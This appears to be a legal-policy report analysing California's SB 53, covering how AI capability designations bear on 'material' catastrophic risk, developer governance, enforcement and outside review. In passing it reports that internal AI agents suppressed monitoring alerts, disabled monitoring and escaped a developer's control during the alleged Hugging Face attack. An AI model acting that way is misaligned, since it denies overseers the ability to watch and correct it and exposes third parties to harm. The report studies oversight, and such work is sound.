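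The bill's history suggests that a risk is not material if a search engine poses nearly as much of it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the expert group that advised Newsom after his veto. The group recommended focusing on risks beyond those that society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines, and the committee's staff wrote that the bill defines catastrophic risk "to that end".

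| Reading of "material" | 0.001 a year | 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability weighed against magnitude | Probably material | Material |
| Floor of 1 in 1,000 a year | Just material | Material |
| Floor of 1 in 100 a year | Not material | Just material |
| More than trivial | Probably material | Material |

Weighing probability against magnitude suits SB 53 best, since the Act, like securities law, is mainly about disclosure. But the choice of reading matters less for a rate of 0.01 than for a rate of 0.001. The two rates differ only in the tail probability, and a capability level provides very little information about that probability.

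### "Unreasonable risk" in SB 1047

SB 1047 used a different standard. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could "cause or materially enable critical harms" and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on the benefits of taking it and the cost of avoiding it. Suppose a model adds an expected 0.01 billion-dollar incidents a year but helps defenders prevent 0.05. Releasing it may be reasonable, yet the added risk could still be material, because SB 53's definition does not subtract benefits. A risk can also be unreasonable without being material. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $10,000 a year, so ignoring it would be unreasonable if a $1,000 fix would remove it, even though few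 people would call the risk material.

A High designation would have been more useful evidence under SB 1047 than under SB 53. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered a single attack or a "series of cyberattacks," whether the model carried them out or gave "precise instructions" for them. This definition fits a model that helps people attack more often. SB 53 has a higher dollar threshold, and its single-incident and oversight conditions exclude many such attacks.

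Under SB 1047, a finding of unreasonable risk would have blocked a release, so courts might have demanded strong evidence. But a finding of catastrophic risk under SB 53 mainly affects what a developer must assess and disclose, so a lower standard is easier to accept.

Newsom's veto message offers some support for looking beyond capability. He objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", and he wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science". But his main complaint was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, and he was not discussing capability levels.

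California's nuisance claim is closer to SB 1047's standard than to SB 53's. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's testing outweighs the testing's social value. If the state wins, the ruling may help define an unreasonable risk without settling what counts as a material risk.

### The argument that a designation is enough

Someone who thinks that a High or Critical designation establishes a catastrophic risk could argue as follows:

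1. A model at either level can carry out serious cyberattacks or remove obstacles that hold attackers back.
2. The developer wrote in its framework that such an ability could lead to harm far above SB 53's thresholds.
3. By placing the model at that level, the developer showed that it foresaw harm of that kind.
4. When the possible harm is so large, even a small probability makes the risk material.
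5. SB 53 requires only a risk, so nobody has to show that an attack is likely.

The bill's history somewhat supports this argument. The committee's staff wrote that each kind of conduct in the definition "represents a capability" that had once required expert knowledge. A developer whose model crosses one of its own thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" has arguably conceded that the model has such a capability.

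The argument is weak where it infers from the size of the harm that the risk is material. That inference also needs a probability, even if a small one, and a designation does not provide it. In the worked estimate, the same model would have the same designation whether it adds 0.1 incidents a year (without safeguards, at the higher tail probability) or 0.001 (with safeguards, at the lower one).

Even if a rate of 0.001 is material, as a supporter might argue, a Critical model's rate can be much lower. A model that only a few researchers use on isolated computers might add one incident in a million years and would still be designated Critical. A developer can therefore concede that a model's abilities "could pose" a catastrophic risk without conceding that its actual use of the model poses one.

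### The argument that a designation is never enough

The opposite argument also starts from the definition:

1. A finding requires a foreseeable and material risk of one incident that exceeds the legal thresholds and involves the covered conduct.
2. A capability level describes what a model can do, usually in tests without safeguards or active defenders.
3. The level therefore contains no estimate of how many attacks will occur, how much damage they will do or how many the safeguards will stop.
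4. Evidence that leaves out a required element cannot establish it.

The last step is too strong, because people can fill gaps in the evidence with common knowledge. Nobody needs shooting statistics to conclude that leaving a loaded gun in a school playground creates a material risk. Suppose a developer found that its model could turn zero-days into self-spreading malware without human help, then let anyone download the model. Given what NotPetya did, a court could similarly and reasonably find a catastrophic risk without calculating a rate.

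A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the finding in that example depends on the unrestricted release and the history of earlier attacks as well as on the designation. But this makes the argument less important, because a court or official would nearly always know how the developer had released the model and how much damage past attacks had caused.

A Critical designation should therefore carry more weight than a High one. It is strong evidence that harm is foreseeable, and if the model is widely released with weak safeguards, it could also support a finding that the risk is material. A High designation usually needs much more supporting evidence, especially if the model received it for helping people find software flaws.

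### A duty to investigate

A more defensible position is that a designation obliges the developer to find out whether the risk is catastrophic. Under section 19 of California's Civil Code, a person who knows enough to make a prudent person inquire into a fact has notice of that fact if an inquiry might have revealed it. By analogy, a developer that rated a model Critical and chose not to estimate the possible damage could not rely on its ignorance.

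SB 53 already contains part of this duty. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer bases safeguards on its assessments and how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. But the Act does not specify what the review must examine, so a developer could comply without estimating casualties or damage.

For a High model, the investigation should establish whether the model can run attacks alone and how often customers would let it. For a Critical model, the investigation should test whether the model's exploits could spread without user action and consider which widely shared suppliers the model could reach. In both cases, the developer should estimate how often, with its safeguards in place, incidents of the scale set by the statute would occur each year, even if the range is wide.

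This position also fits SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that rated a model Critical and then, without investigating further, announced that the model posed no catastrophic risk would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. A developer would be much better protected if it had investigated carefully, even if it reached the wrong conclusion.

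The main objection is that developers could avoid the duty by testing less or by raising the threshold for each level. Precautionary designations limit the first tactic, because a developer that has tested too little to rule out a level should apply it anyway, but they don't stop developers from raising thresholds.

### What a precautionary designation proves

A precautionary designation proves that the developer knew the model might have the ability, but it doesn't prove that the model has it. The designation is therefore better evidence that a risk was foreseeable than that it was material.

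The effect on the estimated risk depends on how likely the model is to have the ability. Suppose a model would add 0.01 incidents a year if it were truly High and 0.002 if it were not. If the chance that it is High is 10%,

added incidents per year = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0028

If the chance is 70%, the rate is 0.0076. A developer that published its own probability would make the designation far more informative.

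A risk can be foreseeable even when it is uncertain whether the model has the ability that would create it. A building owner who knows that a beam may be cracked can foresee a collapse before an engineer confirms the crack. Similarly, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. The announcement is evidence that OpenAI could foresee the dangers associated with that level before it confirmed the designation.

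### A published level as an admission

Under California's rules of evidence, one side in a lawsuit can generally use the other side's own statements against it. These statements are not binding, so the developer can still explain or contradict them. A firm Critical designation would help show what the developer believed about its model on a particular date, but it would not be an admission that the model posed a material risk of a billion dollars in damage unless the developer had also written that.

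California's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own public disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives two examples. OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and it later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Attorney General Bonta also noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

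These statements are relevant to the state's claim, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". A published capability level could also be relevant to it. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem.

If developers' candid statements become evidence against them, they may become less candid. They could run fewer tests, write vaguer reports or define their levels so that fewer models qualify. A company that publishes careful warnings could also look worse in court than a competitor that never examined its models.

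But developers also face legal risks if they withhold information. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators, and the state accuses the company of misleading the public. SB 53 requires developers to publish risk summaries. They may redact these, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. To explain the purpose of these disclosures, the committee's staff pointed to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

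Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code suggests a possible compromise. It prevents people from using precautions taken after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that fear of a lawsuit does not discourage repairs. The section would rarely protect a capability designation, because developers usually make one before any harm occurs. But a court could apply similar reasoning by accepting a designation as evidence of what a developer knew and requiring separate evidence that the risk was material. Developers would then have less reason to avoid the High and Critical labels, but would still be accountable for ignoring risks they had identified.

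## Who makes the finding and who can challenge it

Before a capability level can serve as evidence in court, someone has to assign it and decide what it means for the risk. SB 53 leaves both decisions to the developer. Outsiders can challenge some of the results, but few can see the evidence behind them.

### The decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group first reviews the test results and safeguards. It can recommend releasing the model, request more tests of the safeguards or propose stronger ones. But the company's leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice.

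Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew, so the chief executive could replace a member who kept opposing releases by waiting for the term to end. There is no public evidence that this has happened. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information.

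Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive, and it can do so "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework does not require the committee to approve a release in advance, so its review might come after customers have the model.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, the company's SB 53 document. OpenAI presents material changes to the same board committee "for oversight". For each model, staff must write down why they consider the risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. They may consult outside experts but don't have to.

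Neither framework assigns anyone to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". The Safety Advisory Group can judge what a model can do, but it has no obvious expertise in interpreting statutes. Lawyers have that expertise but need the group's help to understand the tests. If the lawyers make the finding, attorney-client privilege may keep their reasoning out of court, so that outsiders see only the conclusion.

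California also has some influence over this process outside SB 53. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which credits Politico. The agreement may let him challenge how OpenAI reaches its decisions, but it does not bind other developers.

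### Google's "appropriate governance function"

Google writes that an "appropriate governance function" decides whether a model's residual risk is acceptable. It does not say whether this function is a committee or a single executive, or who could overrule it. In the framework's one paragraph on governance, Google states that it has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities, but it mentions only legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems.

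The function has considerable discretion. Google may give a model to a few trusted testers without a full capability assessment if the function decides the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL.

OpenAI's more detailed account is easier to criticize because it shows how much power the chief executive has. Nobody outside Google can tell whether its process is stricter or weaker than OpenAI's. Google's paragraph may be enough for California's law, but perhaps not for New York's, which will require more detail from January 2027.

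### Breaking a promise and being wrong

No California official has to approve a developer's thresholds, its assessment or the release of a model. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches using third parties to assess risk, but it does not require the developer to use any. A developer could truthfully state in its transparency report that no outside evaluator took part.

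A large developer can face a penalty under SB 53 for failing to:

- publish or send a compliant document;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements;
- report a critical safety incident;
- follow its own framework.

The list does not include misjudging the risk. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test whether a model's exploits can spread without user action, then skips the test. It has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. Another developer runs every test it promised and reasonably but wrongly concludes that its model poses no catastrophic risk. The model later carries out an attack that causes $3 billion in damage. This developer must report the incident, but its mistaken conclusion does not by itself violate SB 53.

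It could still face a lawsuit under other laws, such as a negligence claim by a victim, because the Act's duties add to existing ones, according to AGORA's copy of the Act.

The protection covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so sincerity does not excuse a careless claim. If the Safety Advisory Group had warned of a material risk and leadership then announced that there was none, the group's written reasoning would be strong evidence that the announcement was unreasonable.

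The protection also covers only statements. If a developer sincerely misreads its own framework and omits a required safeguard, it may be able to defend its public claim that it complied, but the Act gives it no good-faith defense for the omission.

### The Midas Project's allegation

Such a case might arise from a complaint like the one the Midas Project made in February 2026, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards against misaligned behavior.

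OpenAI disputes that it made this promise. It reads its Preparedness Framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. Fortune reported that OpenAI had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it released with the model.

The framework's wording gives each side some support. Its table supports OpenAI by describing the danger that High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could let a model get around OpenAI's own controls. But the next column requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model and does not mention autonomy.

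A second table supports The Midas Project more strongly. One sentence in it calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories", which include cybersecurity. But the sentence appears in the entry for long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could argue that it describes a possible measure for models with long-range autonomy.

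The Midas Project's reading seems somewhat stronger, because two passages set out the safeguards without an autonomy condition. OpenAI's reading is still plausible, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape its controls. But OpenAI has no formal level for long-range autonomy, which weakens its position because outsiders have no published threshold for checking whether the condition applies.

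The state would also have to show that SB 53 covers this promise. OpenAI's official framework under the Act is now the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not require the disputed safeguards at Tier 2, its equivalent of High. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which gives the state some basis to argue that the Act still covers the older promise.

As of early December 2026, the attorney general appears to have taken no public enforcement action over the allegation and to have announced no penalty against any developer under SB 53. The absence of a case does not show that OpenAI complied, because the attorney general may have investigated privately, found the wording too ambiguous or prioritized other matters.

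The Midas Project cannot take the claim to court itself. SB 53 does not give private parties the right to sue over a developer's noncompliance, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

### What the attorney general can do

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. Even a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. A developer with several violations could owe more, but the Act does not explain how to count them, so leaving out one safeguard for three months might be one violation or many.

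SB 53's penalty section does not cover smaller frontier developers, even if they make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 gives the attorney general no specific power to inspect a model or order a new test. In the Hugging Face investigation, Attorney General Rob Bonta used a subpoena instead. The results so far suggest that a subpoena is a slow way to get technical evidence. In the lawsuit, the state complains that OpenAI provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites CyberScoop. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and has published detailed technical and independent reports.

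The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows that the lawsuit's two claims rest on laws older than SB 53. The Associated Press reported that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

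The lawsuit seeks smaller fines per violation, at $2,500 from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. With two named defendants, the state would have to prove 200 violations by each to reach $1 million. The court orders could matter far more to OpenAI than the fines, because the orders could change how it tests models.

The attorney general's office may become better at judging technical evidence. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that the office is building its own expertise through a program on AI oversight, accountability and regulation. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta said in September his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

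### Reports to the Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries about internal use from large developers and reports of critical safety incidents from all frontier developers, who must file these reports within 15 days of discovering an incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

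The office must review developers' incident reports. For the summaries, the Act requires it only to provide a confidential way to submit them and to protect them from unauthorized access. It has no express power to reject a weak assessment or demand a better one. The Act expressly allows it to share incident reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but has no such provision for the summaries.

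Incident reports also depend on the developer noticing the incident and deciding that it qualifies. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring may report long after the incident, or never, without missing it.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office may choose whether to review those reports. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymized and combined information, so readers may learn that incidents are becoming more common but not which developer underestimated its risks.

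In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to expand the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address attacks far below the law's threshold, like the one on Hugging Face. But if developers did the monitoring themselves, the state would still depend on what they found.

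### Employees who disagree

An employee may know things that no report to the state contains, for example that leadership overruled the Safety Advisory Group. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe, even if mistakenly, that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. The second basis is often easier to establish, because showing that the company skipped a promised test does not require the employee to estimate how many people might be hurt.

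If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report was probably a contributing factor, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The employee can recover legal fees. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and normally share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter.

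SB 53's new protections do not cover an engineer who works on an unrelated product and sees alarming test results. An older section of California's Labor Code still protects employees the new protections leave out if they report violations of the Act. Neither set of protections helps if nobody at the company realizes the assessment is wrong.

### What outside judges may see and decide

Other jurisdictions and some developers are adding outside checks, which vary widely in how much the outsiders can learn and what they can do about it.

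| Outside judge | What it can see | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Public documents, employees' reports and what subpoenas produce | Whether to sue |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries about internal use | Which incident reports to pass on to other officials |
| New York's oversight office, from 2027 | Developers' filings | What rules to make under the state's law |
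| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The evidence available to them in the audit | What to conclude in the audit |
| EU AI Office | Documents and, if needed, the model itself | Whether a developer complies with the AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Models that developers agree to share | What to test and report |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company, on agreed terms | Depends on the terms |

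The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers in the table. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

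The EU AI Office can find a systemic risk without estimating the damage from a single incident, so its finding would not settle whether a risk is catastrophic under California law. Its technical findings might still help a California court that had to estimate that damage.

If New York's office made a rule on when a risk is material, companies that operate in both states would probably use it in both, although it would not bind a California court. California could also influence New York. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

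The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what auditors examine. An audit that checks only whether a developer followed its framework could have helped settle The Midas Project's allegation, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a threshold set for $200 billion disasters also suits $1 billion ones. A developer whose threshold is too high could still pass such an audit every year.

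Two California bills from 2025 proposed other models of outside review. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defense in some injury lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient organization. AB 1405 proposed a state system for enrolling AI auditors and reporting their misconduct, which would help with the conflicts of interest that arise when a company pays its own auditors.

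AISI can judge capability better than most regulators because developers let it test models before release and with safeguards off. It found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra could break into a hardened simulated network. But it relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. Its results also mostly concern p, the chance that an attack succeeds, so they would not settle whether a risk is material.

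In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could learn about failed tests, disagreements and unfinished safeguards that a system card might omit. But an evaluator whom the company can remove at will or stop from publishing would have much the same weakness as a member of the Safety Advisory Group. Evaluators would need guaranteed access and the right to report disagreement to someone outside the company to be an independent check.

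### Should developers judge their own models?

Developers know their models best. They can inspect the weights, repeat a test overnight and compare the results with records of how customers use earlier models. Sharing all of this with outsiders creates risks, because a file describing unpatched zero-days would be valuable to attackers.

Developers can also act faster than a regulator. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra to designating it Critical. If a state office had taken six months to reach the same conclusion, staff might have had to work with the model for months without knowing which safeguards it required, or defenders might have had to wait for a useful tool.

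Outside experts can be wrong too. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range, and two did. A regulator that had relied on this prediction would have underestimated the danger.

The main argument against letting developers make the finding is their conflict of interest. A designation can delay a release, add computing costs and keep customers from using a model's most useful abilities. The executive who accepts the risk on the public's behalf is also responsible for the company's revenue, and most of the people who could be harmed have no say. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical shows that a developer can reach a conclusion about its own model that goes against its commercial interests. It is weaker evidence about closer cases, in which an executive could more easily justify a lower rating.

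Developers also lack some of the information needed to answer the legal question. They know a lot about p, but police and intelligence agencies may know more about N, the number of serious attempts, and about which systems attackers plan to target. Insurers and infrastructure operators may know more about how large the losses would be. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with nuclear weapons, which it says nobody can fully study "outside of a classified context".

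When each developer judges its own risk, the findings are hard to compare. One developer might consider a 0.1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack immaterial, while another reports the same chance as a catastrophic risk. The more cautious developer would then look more dangerous. A single outside judge could apply one standard to all developers, but a mistake in that standard would affect all of them at once.

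How much a second judge helps depends on whether it has its own evidence. Suppose a developer fails to recognize 20% of catastrophic risks, and an outside reviewer would miss 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

Now suppose that half of the developer's misses happen because its tests did not reveal the danger, and that the reviewer sees only those tests. The reviewer will miss all of these cases and 30% of the others, so the share that both miss is

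0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 13%

A reviewer who can also run new tests is therefore more useful than one who can only read the developer's files. Adding a second judge also creates more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of safe models and either can stop a release, together they will stop up to 20% of safe models. These false alarms are a good reason not to give every outside reviewer a veto. They are a much weaker objection to a second judge under SB 53, where a finding of catastrophic risk mainly leads to disclosure.

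The developer should make the first finding, since nobody else can do it as quickly or with as much knowledge of the model. For models rated High or Critical, an outside body should be able to see the evidence, run its own tests and add what governments and insurers know about attacks and losses. If it disagrees with the developer, it should publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. Whether a given probability is "material" is a legal question, so a regulator or court should make the final decision and could apply the same standard to every company.
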